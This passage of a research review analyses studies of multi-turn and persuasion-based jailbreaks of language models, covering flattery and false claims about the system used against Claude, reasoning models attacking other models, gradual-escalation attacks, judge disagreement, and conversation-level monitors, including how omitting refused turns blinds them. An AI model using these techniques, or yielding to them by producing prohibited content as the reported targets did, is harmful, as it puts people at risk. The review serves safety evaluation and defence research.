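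In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, CognitiveAttack, to rewrite single requests using combinations of human cognitive biases. They reported an average success rate of 60.1% on 30 models, compared with 31.6% for PAP. They concluded that the weakness the attack exposes is common to current models rather than specific to each one.

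*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* comes closer to a fair comparison because the attacker did not choose which tactics to use on each model. The researchers rewrote 520 harmful requests using each of Cialdini's seven principles and sent every version to six open models. They then ranked the principles for each model by how much harmful information the replies contained, and concluded that each model had a distinct fingerprint. The rankings differ, but they have a lot in common. Reciprocity came last on five of the six models, and the average rank correlation between two models works out at about 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

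That study used a single rewriting model and gave no margins of error for the rankings. If the rewriting model was better at some principles than others, the targets would look more alike than they are, while random error would make them look more different. Commitment also ranked near the bottom, although it was the strongest principle in the Wharton experiments, where the model had actually granted an earlier request. Jordan concludes more generally that a technique's rank depends on how the experimenter carries it out and which models are tested.

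Jordan's own experiment provides the best evidence that models can differ in what persuades them. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with a small request about equally often when asked directly. After first refusing a larger request, Claude complied more often and Gemini less often. The two effects differed by 59.5 points (95% interval 47.5 to 71.7). The effect on compliance was higher for Claude on 50 of the 60 questions and higher for Gemini on only one. Chance or a few unusual questions are unlikely to explain this result.

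But the same experiment shows that a profile may not carry over to other kinds of request. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that each model sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique didn't clearly increase any model's compliance, and Claude Opus 5 complied 13 points less often than when asked directly. An attacker who had profiled Claude with the opinion questions would have chosen a technique that appeared to make it less likely to comply with the other requests.

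### What a causal test would need

An experimenter has to choose techniques at random to find out whether a technique works better on one model than on another. Feng and colleagues propose doing this within conversations. The researcher would stop several conversations at comparable points, keep the history fixed and assign the next technique at random. A separate strong model would write the message, so that a technique would not look weak just because the attacker had little practice with it.

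As in the single-message experiments, each technique would need several wordings and a matched control, and every technique would get the same number of tries. The judge should not help steer the attack, and people should check its accuracy separately for each target.

The test would have to be much larger than BLUEPRINT's. With separate samples and the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would need about 390 requests per technique to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two techniques that each succeed about half the time. Showing that the difference is ten points larger on one model than on another would take about 780 requests for each of the four combinations of model and technique. Using the same requests throughout would reduce these numbers, but 80 requests would probably still be too few to detect anything except very large effects.

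The most direct test of profiling would split the requests in half. Researchers would use the first half to find the best technique for each model and the best technique on average across all models, then compare the two on the second half. If the model-specific technique did better there, the profile would have practical value. Repeating the test with a different kind of request, and again after the developer updates the model, would show whether the advantage holds for other requests and later versions.

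## Long conversations led by a human tester and by AI attackers

PsychJail's trained attacker usually succeeded with its first message, so its results are weak evidence about pressure that builds up over many turns. Two sources published in 2026 cover longer conversations. A tester at Mindgard, a company that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, persuaded Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce prohibited content in a conversation of about 25 turns. Researchers in Germany and Spain had four reasoning models attack nine target models in 2,520 conversations of ten turns each.

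### One conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The fullest account of the Claude conversation is Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, published in May 2026. The tester combined flattery and deference with false information about how the system was working, and the model's replies became more harmful as the conversation went on. Mindgard says the tester never directly requested the prohibited content, but acknowledges that the model would not have offered it in an innocent chat.

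Mindgard found the weakness on 7 February and emailed Anthropic about it ten weeks later. By its account, the only reply was an unrelated message about an account ban. Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, a follow-up published a day after the main report, adds that Mindgard wrote five more times without getting another reply, though its timeline lists only two of those messages. We therefore don't know whether Anthropic reproduced the failure or changed anything in response.

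Press coverage added little independent evidence. Huxiu's *你忽悠AI 的样子，颇有你老板忽悠你时的风采* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, retells the conversation using Mindgard's screenshots and reports no new test. It also claims that leading jailbreakers draw up psychological profiles of models to see which are susceptible to flattery and which to sustained pressure, but it gives no measurements.

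### What a single success can prove

If Mindgard's account is accurate, the conversation shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fail in this way. A test with ordinary requests can miss such a failure. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a joint test of ten chatbots, eight of which helped to plan a violent attack. Claude and Snapchat's chatbot did not, but Mindgard later obtained such help from both. The two findings are compatible because Mindgard's tester kept adapting until something worked.

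One success is weak evidence of how often the attack works. If the tester tried only this conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be 2.5% to 100%. If this was the only success in 40 conversations, the interval would be about 0.06% to 13%. Mindgard doesn't report how many conversations it tried. The follow-up mentions "a few rerolls" (regenerated replies) before a later success with Claude. It also calls the model Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 in another, so the version is slightly uncertain.

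We also cannot tell which part of the conversation mattered. Mindgard credits the tester's last message with overcoming the final restraint, but the model read that message together with everything before it. A matched control could show how much the flattery contributed, for example, and would take fairly little effort. A researcher with the complete transcript could generate the last reply a few hundred times, then replace the flattery with neutral wording and repeat the process. However, the model's earlier replies in the transcript would still be reactions to the flattery. Running new conversations with and without flattery would avoid this problem but take more effort.

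Mindgard's own explanation is that Anthropic created the weakness by telling Claude that it deserves respect. It says this instruction comes from both Claude's constitution, a document about the model's values, and its system instructions, the text the model reads at the start of a conversation. If the relevant lines are in the system instructions, anyone with developer access could test this by deleting them and repeating the attack, but Mindgard reports no such test. Its testers also got prohibited content from Grok and Snapchat's chatbot by other methods, so a model can fail without Anthropic's instructions.

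Mindgard's commercial interest is another reason for caution. The company ends its report by telling businesses that they need continuous testing of their AI systems, and it chose Claude partly because Anthropic markets its models as safe. Mindgard therefore has a reason to publish the most dramatic conversation and leave out failed attempts, though that doesn't make the transcript false. If Mindgard published the number of attempts and let an outside researcher replay the conversation, readers would depend less on the company's word.

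### Whether the model doubted itself

Claude's app can display a panel of text that presents the model's reasoning before a reply. During the conversation, the panel included text about humility and the limits of the model's self-knowledge. Mindgard and Huxiu both treat this as self-doubt that the tester then exploited.

A simpler reading is that the model drew reasonable inferences from false information that the tester had given it and that it could not check. If someone tells you that your message never arrived, you can reasonably conclude that something may be wrong with the connection without losing any confidence. Much of the panel's text is an inference of this kind. The panel also described the tester's requests as "legitimate research", which suggests that the conversation had changed what the requests appeared to be. That would fit the reinterpretation account of persuasion, with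 no role for wounded self-esteem.

The panel may also omit some of the model's reasoning. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return their models' raw reasoning to developers in encrypted form, so a readable panel may show only a summary or a selection. Mindgard reports that the panel gave no summary of what Claude was planning when it produced the worst content, so we have no displayed reasoning for the reply that the self-doubt is supposed to explain.

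Sonnet 4.5 may also have treated the conversation as a test. Nolan (2025), in *I think you're testing me*, reports that the model often recognised when people were evaluating it, and the tester had openly presented the conversation as an exploration of its limits. Expressing doubt would be natural in such a conversation, whether or not it affected what the model did next. A researcher could test for an effect by giving the model the same false information, preventing it from writing about doubt, and checking whether it still complied. The model's words alone are weak evidence of a psychological cause, as they were for the chatbots that described their training as trauma.

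### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested many more conversations in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*). The attacker models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all of which can write out a plan that the target doesn't see. Each attacker received a harmful goal and general instructions for pursuing it, then talked to each of the nine targets for ten turns without human help. With 70 goals, this produced 25,200 replies.

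Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a success. The researchers also scored 100 replies, and their average scores agreed very closely with the judges'. The judges agreed less well with one another on exact scores, with a kappa of about 0.52 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This matters because a reply scored 4 counts as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, although the other two judges limit any resulting bias.

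The headline success rate is 97.14%, but it doesn't mean that 97% of conversations succeeded. It means that 68 of the 70 goals produced a top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of an attacker with a target. If every conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, the expected figure would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)^36 ≈ 97.7%

The rates for individual targets are more informative, though a goal still counts as successful if any of the four attackers achieved it. The intervals in the table come from the preprint *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), whose text gives no rates for the other two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

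| Target model | Goals achieved out of 70 | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.8–9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9 | 23.0–44.5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3 | 24.3–46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4 | 49.7–72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4 | 59.9–80.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4 | 59.9–80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0 | 80.8–95.1 |

The 87-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to be due to chance. Claude refused in about half of its replies, and DeepSeek-V3 in only 4%. This is strong evidence that models differ in how easily they yield to a persuasive conversation, but it doesn't show that they yield to different kinds of persuasion, which profiling would require. The attackers had no separate profiling stage. Flattery or rapport-building appeared in about 85% of cases, but the researchers say the tactics mostly followed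 suggestions in the attackers' instructions. The researchers labelled each message separately and did not test which tactics caused the successes.

Claude Sonnet 4's result is compatible with Mindgard's success against Sonnet 4.5. Attacks on Sonnet 4 did achieve two of 70 goals, the models are different versions, and Mindgard's tester had more than twice as many turns and could change approach freely.

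### What the controls rule out

Hagendorff and colleagues first put the 70 requests to the target models directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most replies with the top harm score, but only three. Scores on the direct requests also did little to predict which models would resist in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 had the third-highest average harm score when asked directly, at 0.46 out of 5, close to DeepSeek-V3's 0.52.

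This control gave each target one reply per request, while the attacks gave it 40 (four attackers with ten turns each). If DeepSeek-V3 had a 4.3% chance of failing on every direct request, 40 independent tries at each would succeed on 83% of the requests. That figure is too high, since the three requests that worked were probably easier than the others. The researchers also set the randomness of the replies to zero, so repeating a request in the same words would have changed little. Forty differently worded direct requests would still have been a fairer comparison.

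Comparing the attackers is a better test, because they all had the same number of turns. Across the nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 63 of the 70 goals, Grok 3 Mini 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 and Qwen3 235B only nine. Extra tries alone can't explain this difference, so the content of the messages must have mattered. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

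A second control used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker, with the same instructions as the other attackers but only ten of the 70 goals. Only four of its 900 replies got the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to a high success rate. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the main results count goals rather than replies. If the four top scores came from four different goals, the success rate on the main measure would be 40%.

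The average harm score, which allows a more direct comparison, was 0.89 with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker and 1.85 with DeepSeek-R1, though R1's average covers all 70 goals. Qwen3 235B, also a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55. Reasoning probably helped R1, but it didn't make Qwen3 a good attacker, and testing a single non-reasoning model isn't enough to show that reasoning is essential.

The researchers also tested adding a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received as a defence. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten of the goals, the average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86, and five of 900 replies got the top score. They did not measure whether the instruction also made the targets refuse harmless requests.

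"Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents" describes the danger of "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models becomes better at breaking the safety training of earlier ones. The experiment shows that capable models can attack others, but it doesn't measure a trend across generations. A direct test would run several generations of attackers against the same targets, then repeat the comparison with newer targets.

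### Skill, cost and newer models

Mindgard's attack needed little equipment but relied on a skilled tester, who had experience of breaking other models, improvised throughout the conversation and had to read every reply. Repeating the attack for 70 goals on each of nine targets would take 630 conversations, or nearly 16,000 turns at 25 turns each.

The reasoning models wrote each message themselves and, unlike PsychJail's attacker, needed no special training. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. That is true for anyone who already has good instructions for the attacker, but the team refined theirs through extensive testing and withheld them from the journal version. Given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker seemed unable to succeed. Most of the skill therefore lies in writing the instructions, after which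 each extra conversation takes very little human effort.

Hagendorff and colleagues give no total cost. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got harmful replies from six models for less than $50, which gives a rough idea of what automated attacks can cost. The figure isn't directly comparable because their prompts focused on misinformation and may not have involved long conversations.

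None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. All of Hagendorff and colleagues' models date from before their August 2025 preprint, and Mindgard's follow-up extends at most to Sonnet 4.6. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tests a broader group of 15 closed models with 6,986 multi-turn attacks, an average of about 466 per model, which is enough to estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest much like Mindgard's, but a large set of attacks leaves less room to cherry-pick one striking conversation. The models ranked in a different order when Cisco tested them with 30,090 single-turn prompts.

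## Tests of whether the conversation itself matters

A multi-turn attack can succeed for reasons that have little to do with conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack that revises its approach after each reply, reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one. It credits the gain to gradual steering, and suggests that long exchanges wear down the target's defences. But five turns also give the attacker five chances. If each chance had an independent 35% probability of success, at least one would succeed on

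1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 88%

of requests, slightly more than the attack achieved. Five separate tries would probably do worse than this, because requests vary in difficulty, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse.

There are three main explanations for the success of multi-turn attacks. A long conversation may weaken refusals whatever it contains. If length alone were enough, an unrelated chat of the same length would work as well. Every turn also gives the model another opportunity to fail, and if repeated attempts were enough, the same number of fresh sessions would work as well. Finally, a harmful request may look acceptable because of the order of the steps that led up to it, in which case the same messages should be less effective when shuffled. More than one of these explanations could be true, and their relative importance may differ between models.

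### Gradual escalation and simple persistence

Li and colleagues, who include the creators of HPM, tested the effect of order in two experiments. In one, they put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways: asking directly, rewording the refused request up to ten times in the same conversation (persistence), and approaching it gradually with FITD. In this attack, introduced in *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), each message is only slightly more harmful than the one before.

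On GPT-4o, the direct request succeeded 12% of the time, persistence 18% and gradual escalation 71%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 5%, 9% and 44%. Escalation also succeeded more often than persistence on Llama-3, by 59 percentage points, and on DeepSeek-V3, by 37. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that how an attacker organises a request affects its success, separately from the length of the conversation.

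The experiment shows that asking again in the same conversation achieves little. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations, because repeating a refused request is a poor test of both. Refusals tend to be short, so ten of them probably add less text than ten full answers. They also fill the transcript with examples of the model refusing, which may make a model that follows the pattern of its earlier replies more likely to refuse again.

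Ten fresh sessions would avoid this problem. If each session had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed on about 72% of requests to GPT-4o. With a 5% chance, the figure for Llama-3.3-70B would be about 40%. These estimates are close to the 71% and 44% that escalation achieved. The estimates are again upper limits, but the experiment needed a control with ten fresh sessions to rule out the effect of extra tries.

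When the target refuses, FITD can also insert an intermediate message or try to bring the target's last reply back into line with the prompt. Some of its advantage over persistence may therefore come from these extra steps rather than from the order of its messages.

The judge could also explain part of the gap. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 at any point counted as a success. A gradual conversation produces many replies that approach the forbidden topic without fully answering the request, and a lenient judge may accept some of them. Persistence mostly produces plain refusals, which are easier to score, so a lenient judge would exaggerate the benefit of escalation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran FITD against GPT-4o on a different set of requests. The attack succeeded on 86.8% of them according to FITD's own judge, but on only 17.6% when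 three judges had to agree.

### Changing the order of the questions

The other experiment by Li and colleagues is a better test of order because they kept the number of turns constant. They asked seven open models 50 harmful questions, each preceded by a series of lead-in questions that became steadily more malicious, stayed mild throughout, or came in a mixed order.

On Llama-3, the rising order succeeded on 82% of the questions, compared with 46% after mild lead-ins and 48% after mixed ones. Llama-3 was the only model on which the rising order clearly beat both controls. Mild lead-ins did exactly as well as the rising order on the two Vicuna models, and mixed lead-ins did exactly as well on Mistral. On the other three models, the rising order beat the closer control by only four to eight points, which could easily be chance with 50 questions.

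The Vicuna results suggest that a bad order can make an otherwise successful attack fail, which is not the effect the theory describes. The mixed order succeeded on only 24% and 28% of the questions, compared with at least 96% for the other two orders. Escalation can't explain the high rates, because the mild questions did not escalate. A more likely explanation for the gap is that a malicious question early in the conversation led to a refusal, which made later refusals more likely.

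In all three ties, the average harm scores of the tied conditions also match to two decimal places. This would be surprising in separate runs, so some of the entries may be duplicates and need checking.

Li and colleagues then compared several sequences that never became milder but escalated at different speeds. Success on Llama-3 ranged from 20% to 96%. "Gradual escalation" therefore covers methods with very different results, and the success of one method on a particular model is weak evidence about escalation in general.

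### The same final message with and without its history

In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) used a simpler design on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5 help generate 1,500 scripted conversations of five messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They sent each full sequence to seven models, then sent the final message alone in a new session. The model had one chance to answer the same final request in each version, so the number of tries can't explain a difference.

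| Model | Illegal activities, with history (%) | Final message alone (%) | Offensive content, with history (%) | Final message alone (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.5 | 0.7 | 97.4 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 27.4 | 66.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1 | 11.6 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 11.8 | 80.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
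| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The conversation history made a large difference to some models on requests about illegal activities. GPT-4o mini almost never answered the final message alone but answered a third of the time after the earlier turns. For offensive content, the final message alone succeeded on at least 71% of requests to every OpenAI model, and adding the history lowered the rate by 8 percentage points on GPT-4o and 11 on GPT-5 Mini. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost every request with or without the history.

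The amount of text alone would not easily explain this pattern, because five turns helped with one kind of request and sometimes hurt with the other. In informal trials, Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that more mentions of the sensitive topic led to more refusals. In Jordan's experiments, a harmless opening question lowered compliance on all nine models, which is further evidence that an earlier exchange doesn't automatically make a model more compliant.

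The main limitation is that removing the history removes both its text and its order. Replacing the history with an unrelated conversation of the same length, or reordering its messages, would have separated the two. The 1,500 conversations also come from just two scripts with different topics filled in. The large sample gives a precise estimate of how each model responds to those scripts, but is weaker evidence of how it would respond to others.

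### Equal budgets and stricter judges

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the number of tries and the choice of judge matter by running five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 requests. Each attack first had its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and no restarts. Finally, they counted a success only if three judges agreed. The results on GPT-4o were:

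| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge (%) | 10 exchanges, own judge (%) | 10 exchanges, all three judges (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 67.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 59.8 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 19.5 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 |

Crescendo rose from second-to-last place to first. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by more than half when it could no longer restart with a new approach. X-Teaming and Chain of Attack, which also rely on changing approach after a failure, lost 16 and 12 points respectively on GPT-4o, and 25 and 35 on GPT-5. Much of the reported success of these attacks came from a longer search. FITD needed few extra tries, but the other judges did not confirm most of its successes.

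Requiring three judges to agree probably excludes some real successes, so the last column may be too low. But single judges disagreed widely. Chain of Attack's judge accepted fewer than half as many of FITD's results as FITD's own judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may be too closely fitted to it.

Even with the smaller budget, Crescendo succeeded on 67% of the requests to GPT-4o, though on only 18% of those to GPT-5. The comparison shows that Crescendo's success isn't just the result of an unusually large budget or a lenient judge. But it compares the attacks only with one another, not with sending each plain request ten times, so we can't tell how much of the 67% depended on having a conversation.

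*MultiBreak* measures the effect of extra tries more cleanly, because its dialogues are fixed in advance. The researchers sent each dialogue to a model up to ten times, so the tries differed only through randomness in the model's replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, the share of dialogues that succeeded at least once rose from 80.4% on one try to 93.2% within ten. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it rose from 26.6% to 77.9%.

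The choice of judge affected the measured success rate as much as the number of tries did. The scores above came from GPT-4o mini. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe content, counted 83.3% of the dialogues with the DeepSeek model as successful on the first try. Human raters agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample of that model's dialogues and with GPT-4o mini on only 13%, so GPT-4o mini's figure of 26.6% may be far too low.

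*MultiBreak* also reports that dialogues succeed more often than single messages, and that the gap grows with the number of turns, to up to 45 points in some categories of harm. This is weak evidence that the conversation itself matters, because the single messages came from a different attack generator and were not selected in the same way. The researchers kept only dialogues that had already worked on other models.

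### How much of a successful dialogue is necessary

Other researchers have started with attacks that worked and tried to shorten them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful dialogues of up to five turns from X-Teaming and TROJail. They deleted messages from the beginning and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. If the last k messages of a T-turn attack reached about the same harm score as the original, the earlier ones were unnecessary for repeating it. The "effective horizon" is the smallest k that works:

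H = min { k : score of the last k messages ≥ original score − ε }

Here ε is a small allowed drop in score. In a five-turn attack that needs only its last two messages, H is 2 and H/T is 0.4.

For attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6. In a larger test with 111 successful five-turn attacks, it was 0.51. For two-turn attacks, it was 0.73 with X-Teaming and 0.68 with TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5, if the final message is enough by itself, or 1, if both messages are needed. The final message was therefore enough in about 54% of the two-turn X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones.

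Wei and colleagues conclude that about half of the messages are enough on average, but this is less certain than it appears because the test tries several lengths and records the shortest one that succeeds. Suppose the earlier messages made no difference, and each replay had a 20% chance of matching the original score by luck. The average ratio among five-turn attacks that succeeded on at least one replay would then be 0.51, the same as the reported figure. The true chance may be quite different, but the example shows that an average of one half doesn't prove that half of the history matters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeating each replay would give better estimates. Comparing the success rates at each length would then show what the earlier messages contribute.

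They also distinguish repeating an attack from discovering it. Someone repeating an attack may not need its early messages, but the original attacker may have needed the replies to those messages to work out what to send later.

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 conversations in which human testers had jailbroken a model and combined the testers' messages from each into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The combined prompts succeeded in 70.6% to 95.9% of attempts, depending on the target model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. They also used less than half as much text on average, which is another reason to doubt that these attacks depend on a long transcript.

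Ha and colleagues wrote three versions of each single prompt and took the highest harm score, but gave the original conversation only one try, so some of the single prompts' lead may come from the extra tries. The single prompts also used unusual formats, such as imitation computer code, which may help to get past safety training regardless of what the messages say.

The result does not rule out an effect of order, because the combined prompt keeps the messages in their original sequence. It suggests that earlier steps can help a harmful request succeed even when the model receives them all at once. This casts doubt on whether the model must agree to each step in turn, as the foot-in-the-door theory requires.

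These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments address different questions. Those that compare the same request with and without history show that earlier messages can change the answer, though only for some models and topics. The shortening experiments start with dialogues whose final messages already work, so they are likely to find that much of the history is unnecessary. Together, the results suggest that order plays a limited role. The steps before a request can make a model more likely to accept it, but a few steps may be enough, and they need not be spread over separate turns. Extra attempts explain much of the success of some attacks. The evidence is weakest for an effect of length alone.

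### What an attacker gains from reading the replies

HPM, PsychJail and BLUEPRINT all claim to use the target's reactions. If those reactions matter, an attacker that can't see the replies should do much worse. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the PsychJail team) trained an attacker to write every message before the conversation begins. The target answers each message in turn, but its answers can't change the messages that follow.

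SEMA succeeded on 79.8% of 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1-mini, with one attempt per request and only the last reply counted. Crescendo, which generates each message in response to the previous reply, succeeded on 47.8%, and X-Teaming on 44.7%. SEMA also did better on average across three models, but the GPT-4.1-mini results are the most useful comparison. For most of the reactive attacks, the researchers generated the messages in conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and then reused them on the other two models, so the messages were not responses to those models' own replies.

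The result shows that an attack can work well without reading any replies during the conversation. It doesn't show that reading them is useless, because SEMA's attacker had special training that most of its rivals lacked. During training, it had already learned from how another model responded to its plans. SEMA's advantage also nearly disappeared on GPT-OSS-20B, a more resistant model. On the HarmBench requests, one judge gave SEMA 39.0% and Crescendo 35.2%, and another gave both 15.1%.

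Feng, Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the attacker with different limits on the number of turns. Success against a small Qwen model rose as the limit increased from one turn to seven, then fell at ten. Each version had one scored reply, so extra tries can't explain the rise. But the total length of the attacker's text followed the same pattern as success, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of extra turns from that of extra text. The researchers think the drop at ten turns came from the small attacker model, which may have been unable to write good plans of that length.

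Li and colleagues found better evidence that reacting to the conversation can help an attacker. They built three versions of X-Teaming, each limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan, the second chose between several plans using a numerical score of how well each was doing, and the third used an attacker model that read the whole conversation and decided what to do next. The three versions succeeded on 54%, 64% and 82% of requests with GPT-4o, and on 27%, 34% and 47% with Gemini 3.1 Flash.

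Moving from the fixed plan to the numerical score also gave the attacker more plans to choose from, so that comparison doesn't isolate the value of feedback. Moving from the score to the attacker model is more informative, because both versions had several plans. That change raised success by 10 to 18 points on the four models tested. Some of the gain may come from the attacker model being better at planning in general, but reading the replies probably helped.

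The component tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest the same conclusion, though less directly. The researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the equivalent part of another attack. Success fell most when they replaced its method of writing messages. The two strongest methods of writing messages, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, both used the earlier turns of the conversation. This evidence is only suggestive, because those two methods also differ from the other three in many other ways.

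Reading the model's replies may help an attacker who learns nothing about its psychology. The attacker can reword a request after a refusal, notice that the conversation has drifted off topic, or ask for a detail that the last answer left out, all without knowing whether the model is agreeable or anxious. A vulnerability profile has to help the attacker more than this ordinary feedback does.

Zhang and colleagues also compared X-Teaming, which invents a different strategy for each run, with Crescendo, which uses the same general strategy and relies on randomness to vary the conversation. When they gave both the same rules for revising messages and changing course, Crescendo reached a high success rate sooner, and the two ended up at about the same level after repeated runs. If one strategy with random variation works as well as many different strategies, using a profile to choose between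 strategies may add little.

A direct test would use a yoked control, a method from psychology. An attacker would talk to the target model and write each message in response to its replies. The researcher would then send the same messages to the same model in a new session, where the replies would be slightly different. A third condition would use messages that the attacker had written while talking to a different model. All three conditions would have the same number of turns, tries and words from the attacker, and the researcher would include failed conversations as well as successful ones.

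If the messages worked equally well in all three conditions, reading the target's reactions would have added nothing. If they worked only in the original conversation, the attacker must have been responding to details of that exchange. If the attacker was exploiting a profile specific to the model, the messages should keep working in new sessions with that model but be much less effective when written for a different one. Wei and colleagues came close to testing the second condition when they replayed messages and let the target write new replies, but they used only attacks that had already succeeded or the best points of failed ones. PsychJail's attacker would be poorly suited to this test because it usually succeeded with its first message.

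## Defences that read the whole conversation

A safeguard that checks each message separately can miss a harmful request that an attacker has spread over several turns. Liu and Lin found that adding protective text to the model's input did little to stop HPM, and concluded that defenders should track how a conversation develops. In 2026, several teams built monitors that do this. They stop many multi-turn attacks that older filters miss, but they also interrupt some harmless conversations, and attackers who can keep trying still get past them.

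### Turns, conversations and linked conversations

Li and colleagues describe three levels at which a safeguard can operate. It can examine the current message or reply (turn level), the whole conversation so far (session level), or several conversations together (cross-session level).

A question about how a particular lock works is ordinary, but it is more suspicious in a conversation that has already covered when the lock's owner will be on holiday. If the user raises the two topics in separate conversations, only a safeguard that links those conversations can detect the connection.

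Li and colleagues argue that gradual escalation becomes visible across a whole conversation, but that an attack that splits its goal between separate conversations becomes visible only across those conversations together. Their experiments covered attacks within a single conversation. Their argument about split attacks is reasonable, but it is based on how those attacks work, not on tests of monitors.

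A session-level safeguard also depends on an unaltered transcript. An attacker with developer access can leave out messages that the model refused, as Crescendo does, so the safeguard receives a conversation without refusals. The model provider would have to search its own records of earlier requests to find the missing messages.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a monitor notices something on each of six turns that is three times likelier to come from an attacker than from anyone else. If the six observations are independent, each one multiplies the odds by three:

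odds of an attacker = (1/9,999) × 3⁶ = 729/9,999 ≈ 0.073

Odds of 0.073 correspond to a probability of 0.073/1.073, or about 6.8%. Pooling the turns therefore raises the probability well above the 0.03% it would have been after a single turn, but there are still about 14 innocent users for every attacker with the same record. The probability would pass 50% only after nine such turns.

The signal could be a mild warning that appears on 60% of attackers' turns and 20% of other users' turns. Among 10 million users, including 1,000 attackers, about 47 attackers and 640 innocent people would trigger it on all six turns. A rule that required all six warnings would therefore miss about 953 attackers. A better rule would treat a turn without a warning as evidence of innocence. In this example, each such turn halves the odds that the user is an attacker, because it is half as likely to come from an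 attacker as from another user (40% against 80%).

Multiplying the odds by three for each warning assumes that the warnings are independent. A toxicologist may mention poisons on every turn, but the mentions after the first add little information. If all six warnings reflect the same fact about the user, the probability should stay near 0.03%, and multiplying by three each time overstates the odds by a factor of 243.

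### Keeping a running total

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built a monitor that adds up evidence in much this way. It takes the internal activity of a small Qwen model as it processes the conversation, concentrates on patterns linked to refusal, and gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1. It then converts the score r into log-odds, Λ = log(r/(1 − r)), because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. The running total is

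G_t = max(0, G_t−1 + Λ_t − κ)

where κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The monitor raises an alarm when G reaches a set limit.

For example, if a typical harmless turn scores 0.05, a turn that scores 0.25 adds about 1.85 to the total. Three such turns bring it to 5.5, which exceeds a limit of 5. A filter that blocked only turns scoring above 0.5 would have allowed all three. The total can't fall below zero, so a long harmless opening can't offset higher-scoring turns later.

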